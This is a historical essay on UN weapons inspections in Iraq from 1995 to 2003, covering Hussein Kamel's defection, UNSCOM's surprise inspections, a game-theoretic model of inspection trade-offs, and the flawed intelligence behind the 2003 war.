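| Biological weapons | It made agents in bulk but never put them into weapons | It filled 166 bombs and 25 warheads, and the programme involved more agents and more sites |
| The nerve agent VX | It made only laboratory quantities and gave up in September 1988 | It worked on VX until December 1990 and made it on an industrial scale |
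| Scud-type missiles | It secretly destroyed 89 in 1991 | It destroyed 83, and had inflated the figure to hide work on its own missiles and engines |
| Documents | It destroyed all of them in 1991 | It had kept a large archive |

Inspectors had already exposed the biological programme, its bulk production and the purpose of Al Hakam through accounting backed by suppliers' records. *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions* (Aita, 1995) reported on 11 July, before Kamel defected, that Iraq's admission of the programme had apparently led the Security Council to postpone considering whether to lift the oil embargo. The journalist Robin Wright told Frontline that the whole crisis might have ended in 1995 if Kamel had not defected. That seems too strong, since inspectors had still not accepted Iraq's account of its biological programme.

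But the inspectors had been wrong to think the chemical and missile files were nearly finished. Iraq had recorded six missiles that never existed as destroyed in the material balance, and its secret destruction of weapons in 1991 made such an entry hard to disprove. UNSCOM had asked many questions about VX, but Iraq admitted how large the programme had been only when the papers from the farm forced it to. Inspectors who rely on a material balance can miss a lie if the inspected party controls enough of the entries and makes them add up.

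UN inspectors first interviewed Kamel on 22 August, five days after Iraq admitted weaponising biological agents and two days after it led them to the farm. The defection mattered mainly because Iraqi officials feared what he would say. They did not know how much he would reveal, so they could no longer limit their admissions to what the inspectors already knew.

UNSCOM never fully accounted for Iraq's biological weapons. It supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996, and samples from a dump there contained anthrax spores. This was consistent with Iraq having destroyed its stock at the site, but the samples could not show how much it had destroyed. In January 1999 UNSCOM reported that it had no firm basis for calculating either how much biological material Iraq had produced or how much it had used or destroyed (United Nations, 1999).

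Part of the explanation emerged only after the 2003 war. Rihab Taha, a leading scientist in the programme, told American interrogators that her team had dumped anthrax near the gates of one of Saddam's palaces in 1991. The Washington Times (2005) reported that she never told the inspectors because she was afraid of angering Saddam. An inspector who noticed the gap in her account would naturally have suspected that Iraq was still hiding anthrax, when she was in fact concealing where her team had dumped it.

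### The interview in Amman

Ekeus met Kamel on the evening of 22 August with Maurizio Zifferero, who led the IAEA's Action Team, and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM. They talked for about three hours through an interpreter from the Jordanian court. Smidovich's record of the conversation, UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), shows that Kamel exposed continuing concealment and also said Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

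Kamel said that the Special Guards, a security force close to Saddam, had hidden two Russian Scud launchers, one of them in pieces, in the same place as computer disks on the nuclear programme. When Smidovich asked why Iraq would keep launchers without missiles, Kamel answered that they were the first step towards resuming production. He said that blueprints survived on microfiche and that arms industry staff had taken documents home as instructed. He predicted "a new war of searches". He also confirmed that Al Rashdiya had been the main centrifuge site, and said that Iraq had named Tuwaitha instead to divert attention.

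On biological weapons, Hussein Kamel mostly agreed with what the inspectors told him. Ekeus said the inspectors knew Iraq had filled bombs in December 1990, and suggested 25 as the number of warheads. His answers are weak independent evidence because Iraq had given UNSCOM the same information five days earlier.

Smidovich then asked whether Iraq had destroyed the weapons and agents. "Nothing remained," Kamel replied. He said that not a single missile was left. Towards the end he said he had ordered all chemical weapons destroyed, and added: "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed."

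There were good reasons to doubt Hussein Kamel's account. He first said that Iraq had destroyed the biological weapons after the inspectors came, but changed this to before they came when Smidovich objected that they had found no traces. He remembered the VX programme as ending with the Iran–Iraq war in 1988, but the papers from the farm showed that it had run until the end of 1990. He denied that Iraq had started a crash project in 1990 to build a bomb from its reactor fuel, although the Iraqi government had told the IAEA that it had. He dismissed as a joke the idea that he was responsible for the concealment, which is hard to reconcile with the recordings.

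Kamel's claim that the weapons had been destroyed was more credible than the same claim from Baghdad. He had broken with Saddam and told the inspectors that he would now work against the regime, yet his claim helped the regime's case for lifting sanctions. But it also reflected well on him, since he said that he had ordered the chemical weapons destroyed. UNSCOM could not check the claim without records of the destruction, and in October it reported that it could not rule out remaining stocks of VX.

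Zifferero also showed Kamel the first page of a document faxed in April, supposedly a letter to Kamel about nuclear work. Kamel called it a forgery, and Zifferero said that the IAEA had reached the same conclusion. Zifferero connected it with Khidir Hamza, a scientist who had worked on the nuclear programme and then left Iraq. Kamel called Hamza "a professional liar" who had been useless at his job and was always looking for promotion. This was one defector's opinion of another, and the note does not establish who forged the document. But the IAEA had checked the document independently, and nobody managed to do the same for the claims of the source called Curveball before the 2003 war.

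### How governments later used Kamel's testimony

In October 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Ekeus had met Kamel and obtained useful information. It did not mention Kamel's statement that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons. Kamel returned to Iraq six months after defecting, on Saddam's promise of safety, and was killed within days, along with his brother and other relatives.

Kamel's defection became a standard argument for distrusting Iraq. *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed Its Wmds* (Democracy Now!, 2003) recounts that President George W. Bush referred to it in a televised speech on 7 October 2002, Secretary of State Colin Powell at the Security Council on 5 February 2003, and Prime Minister Tony Blair in the House of Commons later that month. Powell said that Iraq admitted making four tons of VX only after inspectors obtained documents as a result of the defection. UNSCOM's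 reports support a link between the documents and the admission. But Powell's speech was about the danger Iraq posed in 2003, while the VX had been made before 1991, and he did not mention that Kamel had said the weapons were gone.

Bush went further, telling his audience that inspectors believed Iraq had probably made two to four times as much biological agent as it admitted. He called this "a massive stockpile of biological weapons that has never been accounted for". The inspectors' estimate concerned past production. The difference between that estimate and what Iraq could prove it had destroyed was an accounting gap, which Bush presented as an existing stock of weapons.

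The note leaked in late February 2003, less than a month before the invasion. In *The Defector's Secrets*, published in *Newsweek*, Barry reported that Kamel had told the CIA, British intelligence and the UN that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks and the missiles to deliver them. Barry also wrote that the inspectors had kept this quiet to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. A CIA spokesman, Bill Harlow, called the report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". According to the World Socialist Web Site (2003), a British government source told Reuters that officials had checked and that Kamel had "said the opposite".

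Two days after the CIA's denial, the full note was public. It confirmed *Newsweek*'s account of what Kamel had told the UN, but it did not establish what he had told the CIA and British intelligence in separate interviews. The governments could have argued that Kamel told the truth about the programmes but lied or was mistaken about the destruction, and the inconsistencies in the note would have given them some support. But they would have had to disclose that their best-known witness had said the weapons no longer existed.

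## Surprise inspections of Iraq's security services, 1996 to 1998

The Haidar farm documents convinced UNSCOM that senior officials had run a concealment programme for more than four years without the inspectors noticing. UNSCOM had reached its favourable findings of June 1995 on missiles and chemical weapons mostly by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. It now wanted to know how Iraq had hidden so much and whether it was still doing so.

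Iraq said that it had stopped, but in November 1995 UNSCOM learned that Iraq had been secretly buying guidance equipment abroad for banned missiles. The discovery alarmed the inspectors because Iraq had supposedly already confessed everything, according to *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council*, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' text of UNSCOM's briefing. That text matches the concealment section of Butler (1998).

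UNSCOM therefore began to look for the people doing the hiding. A missile can be moved to a different shed every night, but somebody has to order the move, supply the lorries and get them through the checkpoints. If the inspectors could identify the organisation responsible, they might catch it in the act or find its records.

Iraq still blamed Hussein Kamel, and said that only two officers of the Special Republican Guard, the force that protected the regime, had helped him. Officials said they had learned of the farm from a girlfriend of Kamel's, one day before they handed over the boxes. But the farm's manager told inspectors that he had informed the Special Security Organisation (SSO) about the boxes ten days earlier. In August 1996 Iraq admitted that it had invented the girlfriend, and that the government had told its representative to mislead UNSCOM so that inspectors would stop asking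 about the security services. This is in UNSCOM's half-yearly report, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996).

UNSCOM also re-examined aerial images from 1991 and found that Special Republican Guard vehicles had moved the nuclear equipment that Iraq was hiding from the IAEA. By the end of 1998 it believed that a small committee under Saddam's secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud, decided what to hide, that a special unit moved and guarded the material, and that the SSO helped run the unit and watched the inspectors. UNSCOM gave this account in its last major report, circulated as the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). The account drew on several sources who agreed on the main points, but their agreement did not prove that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

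The Special Security Organization (SSO) was also in charge of Saddam's personal security, so an inspector who asked which officers had driven a convoy on a particular night might be asking about Saddam's bodyguards too.

### How a surprise inspection worked

A typical search started with a tip from a government or a defector. UNSCOM's analysts compared the tip with what they already knew. The team prepared and trained in Bahrain, then flew to Iraq. While the team drove to the site, an American U-2 reconnaissance plane or UNSCOM's helicopters could watch for vehicles leaving.

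Inspectors found it hard to keep their visits a surprise. The SSO followed their movements, and later books by an inspector and a journalist report that Iraq could listen to their supposedly secure telephone calls and obtain their faxes. Helicopters had to carry an Iraqi pilot, and UNSCOM told the authorities roughly where they would fly. The United Nations' *Report by the Chief Inspector of UNSCOM 150 on the helicopter incident* (1996) describes a flight on 14 June 1996 to support a team that Iraqi guards had kept out of two military sites since the previous afternoon. Half an hour after take-off, the Iraqi pilot refused to let the helicopter fly over one of the sites because it was "sensitive".

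Iraqi guards could defeat a surprise inspection by delaying it. In March 1996, according to a Washington Institute chronology, inspectors entered a site a day late and reported that all the important documents were gone. Scott Ritter, the American who led many of these searches, said that Iraq changed its hiding arrangements every 30 days. In the Washington Institute's *Uncovering Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1998), a summary of a talk he gave after resigning, he complained that delays made inspections futile and then let Iraq claim there had been nothing to find. He was right, but an inspector who reasons this way can never treat an empty building as evidence of innocence.

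UNSCOM could learn something even when Iraq blocked an inspection. During the standoffs of June 1996, U-2 images showed vehicles moving at SSO and Special Republican Guard premises next to presidential areas, and UNSCOM judged that they were moving hidden material. But a bodyguard service might also move its vehicles when foreign inspectors, some of them American, arrived near the president, and the images could not show which explanation was right.

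### Sensitive sites and presidential palaces

In June 1996 Iraq refused the UNSCOM team entry to four of the six sites it wanted to search. The Security Council demanded immediate access on 12 June, but Iraqi guards turned the inspectors away again the next day. Rolf Ekeus flew to Baghdad and on 22 June agreed a compromise with Tariq Aziz. Iraq promised access to every site, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "legitimate security concerns". Ekeus issued special rules for sites that Iraq called sensitive. Inspectors would accept some delay before entering, during which nothing was to move in or out.

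Ekeus expected very few sites to be called sensitive, but Iraq applied the label to sites of the Special Republican Guard, the much larger Republican Guard and three security services. These included most of the places that UNSCOM now suspected. According to the US Department of Defense's *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities?*, he accepted the rules because he thought he had no other way to make Iraq comply. He also argued that they gave inspectors new rights, such as taking samples of documents that had nothing to do with weapons. Iraq then used the rules to delay and limit searches.

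The next confrontation came less than a month after the agreement. On 16 and 18 July Iraqi officials stopped a team on the road to a transport and communications base of the Special Republican Guard, saying that the route ran through "presidential areas". Aziz then offered to escort inspectors to the base himself. Iraqi officials conceded that vehicle movements nearby could have looked suspicious, but said the lorries had been carrying concrete pillars the size and shape of Scud missiles. Iraq refused UNSCOM's request to see the pillars.

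The freeze also failed. On 13 September 1997, an Iraqi officer aboard an UNSCOM helicopter manhandled an inspector who was trying to photograph vehicles moving inside a sensitive site, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. The Acronym Institute reported that Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had replaced Ekeus that July, complained publicly about the breach. In October, Butler asked Iraq to review the rules. Within days, Iraq was turning away American inspectors. A letter published by the United Nations (1997) says that officials at Habbaniyah airfield refused entry to two of them on 2 November, while the rest of the staff continued to Baghdad.

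The palaces were the hardest case for both sides. They were numerous and large enough to hide serious weapons work, so inspectors could not declare Iraq free of banned weapons without searching them. But Saddam lived in them, and a search would expose how his guards protected him. In February 1998, UN secretary-general Kofi Annan went to Baghdad and persuaded Saddam to admit inspectors accompanied by diplomats. According to the Washington Institute, the agreement soon broke down.

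### What the searches found

Inspectors found no hidden weapons in their searches of the security services, but they regularly found files missing, rooms emptied and computers wiped. In September 1997 they obtained an SSO document about biological materials with both civilian and military uses, but Iraq then kept a follow-up team out of an SSO site in a presidential area.

The inspectors made their most important find at Air Force headquarters in July 1998, a record of the chemical bombs Iraq had used in its war with Iran. Iraqi officials immediately took it from the chief inspector, but team members had already noted some of the figures. According to the record, Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer bombs than it had declared. Either Iraq had about 6,000 more bombs left over than it admitted, or one of the two sets of wartime figures was wrong. Ritter said in his talk that he thought several thousand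 bombs might still be in Iraq.

He made much stronger claims about other weapons. He said UNSCOM had information that Iraq was hiding three nuclear bombs, complete except for their cores, and that this information included the names of the SSO officers involved and the type of lorry they used. He estimated that Iraq still had between five and twelve operational missiles. American searches after the 2003 invasion found no such weapons. The detail had made the nuclear story sound reliable, but UNSCOM never got to check it on the ground.

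UNSCOM's ordinary accounting did better in these years. By October 1997 it could account for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported, partly because laboratories in France, Russia and the United States had identified engine remains from 83 of the 85 that Iraq claimed to have destroyed in secret. But when inspectors dug at Al Alam in September 1997 for parts of Iraq's home-made missile engines, they found only 10–15% of what should have been there. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1997) reports that the recovered parts fitted into one 12-ton vehicle, although Iraq had spoken of nine truckloads. Iraq then said, without offering documents, that it had secretly dug up the site in 1992 and melted most of the parts to hide how far its engine programme had got.

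In June 1998 UNSCOM conceded to the Security Council that its concealment inspections had been inconclusive and had come "at a considerable political cost". The Council was by then badly divided. Hatt (2001), a former British member of UNSCOM, thought in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* that once the Council showed these divisions, the inspectors worked less well and eventually could not work coherently.

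### Spying, bombing and a new inspectorate

UNSCOM could not collect secret intelligence itself, so it relied on governments, including Israel's, to provide it. Its mandate allowed this, since the Council had asked member states to help. The risk was that UNSCOM might also pass information to those governments. In September 1996 Iraq's foreign minister complained to the secretary-general that the United States was using UNSCOM to gather military intelligence. Ekeus called the charge baseless.

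The charge that the United States used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq was at least partly true. In January 1999 American newspapers, citing officials, reported that the United States had collected intelligence through UNSCOM and had used a UN team to plant spying devices. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Ritter said that the United States had "perverted the UNSCOM process", according to the Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999). He also said that Iraq's obstruction had forced UNSCOM to make extraordinary efforts to get what Iraq was withholding.

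In mid-December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating, UNSCOM's inspectors withdrew, and American and British forces attacked Iraq for four days. Iraq announced that the inspectors could not return. IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999) reports that a UN panel then argued for less intrusive inspections but insisted that disarmament continue.

A year later the Security Council created UNMOVIC, based on a British and Dutch proposal, with France, Russia and China abstaining. The UN now paid the inspectors directly, which removed the most obvious conflict of loyalty, but an inspector could still report to an intelligence service at home.

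### Why Iraq obstructed the inspectors

Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, a reasonable suspicion in 1996 given how much Iraq had hidden until the year before. According to Coe and Vaynman's summary of the post-war findings, however, Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Some of what it hid after that was probably evidence of earlier lies, as at Al Alam.

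After the invasion, a different explanation, called "deterrence by doubt", became popular. It holds that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have chemical or biological weapons, so he gave up enough to weaken the case for sanctions but never enough to remove all doubt. *Beware of Dog*, an article in a student journal, finds this feasible based on his FBI interrogations. Those interviews are weak evidence for a policy of bluff, because he gave them as a prisoner, years after the events, and had good reason to present his conduct as strategy.

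Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist, tested the theory against records that American forces captured in 2003. According to Coe and Vaynman, he found nothing in them to support it and much that contradicted it. On tapes among these records, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime's internal security. Koblentz concluded that Saddam was protecting himself. The United States was helping his opponents throughout these years, and he had survived uprisings, coup plots and assassination attempts.

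The pattern of obstruction fits this explanation better than it fits a bluff. Almost all the visits Iraq blocked involved palaces, the SSO and similar places. UNSCOM regularly monitored more than 250 other sites, and in October 1996 it reported mostly good cooperation there, despite some lapses in reporting. If Saddam had wanted Iran to suspect that he had chemical weapons, he could have kept inspectors out of chemical plants.

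UNSCOM chose the security services' sites because it thought they held the weapons, so the pattern does not count against hidden weapons in the same way. Iraq would have kept inspectors out of the same buildings whether they held missiles or only bodyguards' rosters. The private recordings and the searches after 2003 that found no such weapons distinguish the two explanations, but nobody outside the regime had this evidence in 1998.

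Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that Iraq's leaders did not know how much to reveal. New admissions made the Council less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. The leaders also had trouble controlling their subordinates. This could explain some of the confusion in Iraq's declarations even if there was no master plan, and it is compatible with Koblentz's account of the blocked sites.

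### A model of the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model of what they call the transparency–security trade-off, in which access sufficient to prove compliance can also expose the inspected party to attack. In the model, state A wants to be sure that state B is not arming. Each year the two states divide something worth 1, though A can go to war instead. B can secretly invest in weapons, and A may not notice. Inspections make A more likely to notice, but A may also learn things from them that would help it win a war.

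| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much next year counts compared with this one | 0.9, so the whole future is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10 |
| k | Yearly cost to B of secret arming | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that a year of secret arming succeeds | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that A detects a year of secret arming that has not yet succeeded | Depends on inspections; 0 without them |
| W_A, W_B | What A and B get if war starts before B has armed | 6 and 2 without inspections |
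| N | What B gets from war once it has armed | 8 |
| V | What B expects if there is no deal | 2, because A attacks |

The values are made up for illustration. Without a deal, A attacks at once, because war is worth 6 to it and waiting a year is worth only about 5.7. War destroys 2 of the 10, so both sides could gain from an agreement in which B stays disarmed and A rewards B. When inspections would help A in a war, such an agreement has to meet two conditions.

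B must not gain by cheating in secret:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − W_B) − k

S is the amount that peace saves, 10 − W_A − W_B. The left side is the largest reward A can withdraw, multiplied by the chance that the cheating becomes known, either because A detects it or because B succeeds and reveals its new weapons. The right side is what B can expect to gain from cheating, minus the cost.

The agreement must also be safe for B:

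1 + δW_A − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The left side is the sum of what A could get by using its new knowledge to attack and what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If the sum is more than 10, no division of the 10 can keep both sides in the agreement.

Suppose inspections detect half of all secret arming, so τ is 0.5, and reveal little that is militarily useful. The inspections raise A's war value from 6 to 6.25 and lower B's from 2 to 1.75. In the first condition, the left side is 1.08 and the right side about 1.03, so B does not cheat. The second condition also holds, because the total of about 9.4 is less than 10, so a deal is possible.

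Suppose A also learns from the same inspections where B's leader sleeps, which raises A's value from war to 7 and lowers B's to 1. The first condition then fails because 1.08 is less than 1.16, and the second fails because the total is about 10.08. If the military value of what inspectors learn grows in proportion to τ, inspections must detect at least 57% of secret arming to deter B, but a detection rate above about 45% is unsafe. No level of access satisfies both conditions, so Coe and Vaynman's model rules out any agreement that depends on inspections.

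The more surprising result is that if inspections reveal nothing of military use, a deal is always possible, however tempted B is to cheat, because B can allow enough inspection to make cheating hopeless. Fear of cheating alone therefore can't explain why arms control fails. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union gave up on "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile factories and later signed a treaty with narrower ones. These included a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

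Coe and Vaynman place Iraq among the cases where no deal was possible. Its scientists still knew how to make the weapons, American intelligence had missed much of its earlier work, and the places that most needed inspecting were the ones that kept Saddam alive. Iran now makes a similar objection, that inspections help its attackers. A neutral inspector who reported only whether Iraq was complying could in principle have avoided this trade-off between verification and security, but Iraq had good reason to doubt that UNSCOM was such an inspector.

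Coe and Vaynman go too far in claiming that without the trade-off the United States could have satisfied itself that Iraq was complying, and the war would not have happened. Their evidence that enough access was possible is that American teams had it after the invasion, but by then there was no regime left to protect. Their model also assumes that A can reward B for complying, but in March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that sanctions would stay until Saddam was gone. In the model, A can miss cheating but never wrongly accuses B. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, though a higher rate would make agreements harder to sustain. False alarms were common in Iraq because Washington treated any refusal of access as a sign of weapons.

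## The mistaken finding that Iraq had weapons, 2002 to 2003

After UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, no outsider searched Iraq for weapons for almost four years, though the IAEA still checked a store of uranium at Tuwaitha once a year. American intelligence agencies had no embassy in Baghdad to work from and very few informants, and at first they admitted how little they knew. In December 2000 they reported no major steps towards a new nuclear programme and could not confirm any production of biological agents. In October 2002 they told the president and Congress that Iraq had both biological and chemical weapons.

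The WMD Commission's *Case Study* traces the mistaken finding source by source. President Bush set up the commission in 2004 under former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman. The commission told him that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's suspected weapons, according to the Arms Control Association.

### The October 2002 estimate

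A National Intelligence Estimate sets out the joint view of the American intelligence agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* records that in September 2002, during the debate about attacking Iraq, senators asked for one on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and that the agencies had never before written one devoted to that subject. They finished it by the start of October.

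The CIA's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) contains the main conclusions. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles, and that it was continuing all its weapons programmes and expanding some. They had moderate confidence that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon but would probably have one by 2007 to 2009. They had low confidence in their ability to say when Saddam would use such weapons or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. They put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes, much of it made in the previous year, but admitted they had "little specific information" about it.

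They also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of these programmes. This worry was reasonable after 1991, but no search could have refuted it.

Some agencies dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy thought Iraq was rebuilding it, but that the main piece of evidence, a purchase of aluminium tubes, was unrelated to the programme. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq intended to use its small drones to spread germs or chemicals.

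The public version expressed less doubt than the classified one. In the classified version, the agencies wrote that they judged they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts. The CIA's public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, stated instead that "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts." The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that the CIA had also cut an admission that the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programme.

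Few experts would have disputed the general finding that Iraq had weapons. In an article published by Brookings (2016), former CIA analyst Kenneth Pollack describes a 2002 meeting with nearly twenty former inspectors. Somebody asked whether anyone in the room doubted that Iraq was running a secret centrifuge plant, and nobody did. The inspectors had seen how much Iraq hid before 1991 and did not want to be fooled again.

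### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of 81 mm-wide tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy. They got samples from a shipment stopped on its way to Iraq. The CIA concluded that the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, thought Iraq wanted them for artillery rockets.

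The evidence that the tubes were for rockets was very good. Iraq already made an 81 mm rocket from tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions, and had declared this to inspectors in 1996. The tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to work well as centrifuge rotors. The Energy Department's laboratory at Oak Ridge found that they could enrich uranium, but only poorly. A centrifuge that Iraq had built with German help before 1991 would have done four to five times as much enrichment work. Producing enough uranium for one bomb a year would have taken 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made from the tubes. Iraq was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, far more than any country building a secret bomb had ever run.

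The CIA relied on the US Army's conventional weapons experts, who said the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets. Those experts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, although the Energy Department had circulated them in August 2001. One CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency rejected the idea in September 2002, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. When Iraq said they were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story.

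All the agencies agreed that the tubes could serve in a centrifuge, and the CIA told policymakers about this consensus. But it was weak evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, because it was equally consistent with Iraq wanting them for something else. A fermenter at Al Hakam had been weak evidence of anthrax for the same reason.

Once back in Iraq, IAEA inspectors could examine the rocket programme. On 7 March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign that the tubes were for anything other than rockets. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, came to the same view. The group also explained the tight manufacturing tolerances that had impressed the CIA. The rockets were inaccurate, the head of Iraq's arms industry demanded quick results, and frightened engineers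 tightened the specifications without working out what was wrong. A few oddities remained, such as Iraq's use of lower-quality home-made tubes just before the war, but none pointed to centrifuges.

### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, which is concentrated natural uranium. Iraq already had about that much yellowcake and low-enriched uranium at Tuwaitha, under IAEA inspection. The agencies mentioned the deal in the body of the estimate but left it out of the main conclusions. The State Department's bureau called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious".

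On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers that were supposed to document the sale. State Department analysts soon doubted that the papers were genuine. The CIA officers who received them neither kept copies nor sent them to headquarters, and the agency's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for months. Meanwhile they kept answering questions from the White House and the Pentagon as if the report were sound. In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, Bush said that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa.

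When the IAEA got the papers from Washington, it saw at once that they were forged. It did not need access to Iraq to discover this. The papers had the wrong letterhead, misspelt words and incorrect titles for officials, and cited an outdated law. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that the documents were not authentic. The CIA agreed and withdrew its reports in April, after the invasion.

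It is less clear whether Iraq had ever shown an interest in Niger's uranium. At most, an Iraqi official hinted at a purchase that never took place. A former prime minister of Niger told an American envoy in 2002 that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999. He said he took this to mean yellowcake and let the subject drop. Lord Butler's review of British intelligence, published in July 2004, called the British claim well founded because it rested on other reports of Iraqi contacts. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq sought uranium abroad after 1991. It also found a document showing that Baghdad had turned down an offer from a Ugandan businessman.

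### Curveball's mobile laboratories

The finding that Iraq had biological weapons depended on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. He said that Iraq had put its biological weapons plants on lorry trailers to hide them from inspectors.

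The Germans would not let the Americans interview him, and said among other things that he spoke no English. The one American who met him, in May 2000, noticed that his English was excellent and that he had a bad hangover. The DIA did not try to check who he was or what he could have known, because it thought that was the analysts' job. The CIA's analysts found that such trailers would work, but nobody established whether he was telling the truth.

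Satellite pictures contradicted him by showing a wall across the route that he said the trailers took at the site. The analysts dismissed this evidence and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites.

In the estimate, the agencies cited several sources for the mobile plants. There were three besides Curveball, and each had supplied a single report. The DIA had labelled one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but forgot to withdraw his report, so analysts kept using it. Another retracted his story in October 2003. A policymaker who kept seeing new reports on mobile laboratories would naturally have thought the evidence was growing, when almost all of it came from Curveball.

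In the autumn of 2002 a German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that he thought Curveball might be a fabricator, and advised against meeting him: "You don't want to see him because he's crazy." At a heated meeting on 19 December one of the division's officers argued that the CIA should not rely on Curveball. An analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated, and the analyst's view prevailed. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's own station cautioned that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's reports. On 5 February Colin Powell presented the mobile laboratories Curveball had described to the Security Council. The division chief says that he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, before the speech. McLaughlin does not remember the warning, and the WMD Commission could not settle who was right.

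Three days after the speech, UNMOVIC's biological inspectors went to the site and found the wall. The Iraq Survey Group later found no trace of mobile weapons plants, and judged that two trailers the CIA had identified as such plants in May 2003 were for making hydrogen. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

### What the inspectors did and reported

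Facing the threat of invasion, Iraq let inspectors return under Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002. From 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which nobody had inspected before. The IAEA's team worked alongside it on nuclear matters.

On 27 January Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, told the Council that Iraq was giving prompt access but did not seem to have genuinely accepted that it must disarm. He listed questions Iraq had left open, including what had happened to 6,500 chemical bombs and to the 8,500 litres of anthrax it said it had destroyed in 1991. On 14 February he reported that his teams had found no banned weapons apart from a few empty chemical munitions. They had also established that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, could fly further than the permitted 150 km, and in March Iraq began destroying its stock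 under their supervision. On 7 March Blix said that the remaining tasks would take months, not weeks or years.

UNMOVIC also tested the intelligence by inspecting suspect sites that governments had identified. Blix told the BBC that June that his teams had found something at only three of these sites, and no weapons of mass destruction at any. If these tips were the best the agencies had, as he assumed, the results were also evidence of how reliable their other claims were.

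ElBaradei could be more definite, and reported on 7 March that three months of intrusive inspections had produced no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme.

*Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (Tierney, 2008) describes how the US government repeatedly tried to influence the inspectors' language, because it needed them to report a serious breach to win Council votes for war. Tierney argues that it had little success because the inspectors answered to the Council as a whole, so no single member, however powerful, could give them orders. Some senior US officials concluded that Blix was a liar. The Council never authorised the war, and the invasion began on 20 March, two days after the inspectors left.

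### What was in Iraq

Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, led the Iraq Survey Group when it published its main report in 2004. Unlike any previous inspectors, the group had access to the captured files and to the regime's leaders, who were in custody.

| Question | Most US agencies, October 2002 | Inspectors, March 2003 | Found after the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | Restarted | IAEA: no sign of it | Ended in 1991 |
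| Aluminium tubes | For centrifuges | IAEA: for rockets | For rockets |
| Biological weapons | In stock, with mobile plants to make more | UNMOVIC: none found, old stocks unaccounted for | Stocks apparently destroyed in 1991–92, no mobile plants |
| Chemical weapons | 100–500 tonnes of agent | UNMOVIC: some empty munitions, old stocks unaccounted for | No substantial stocks, no sign of production after 1991 |
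| Missiles | New ones over the range limit, and up to a few dozen hidden Scuds | UNMOVIC: new ones over the limit | New ones over the limit, no Scuds |

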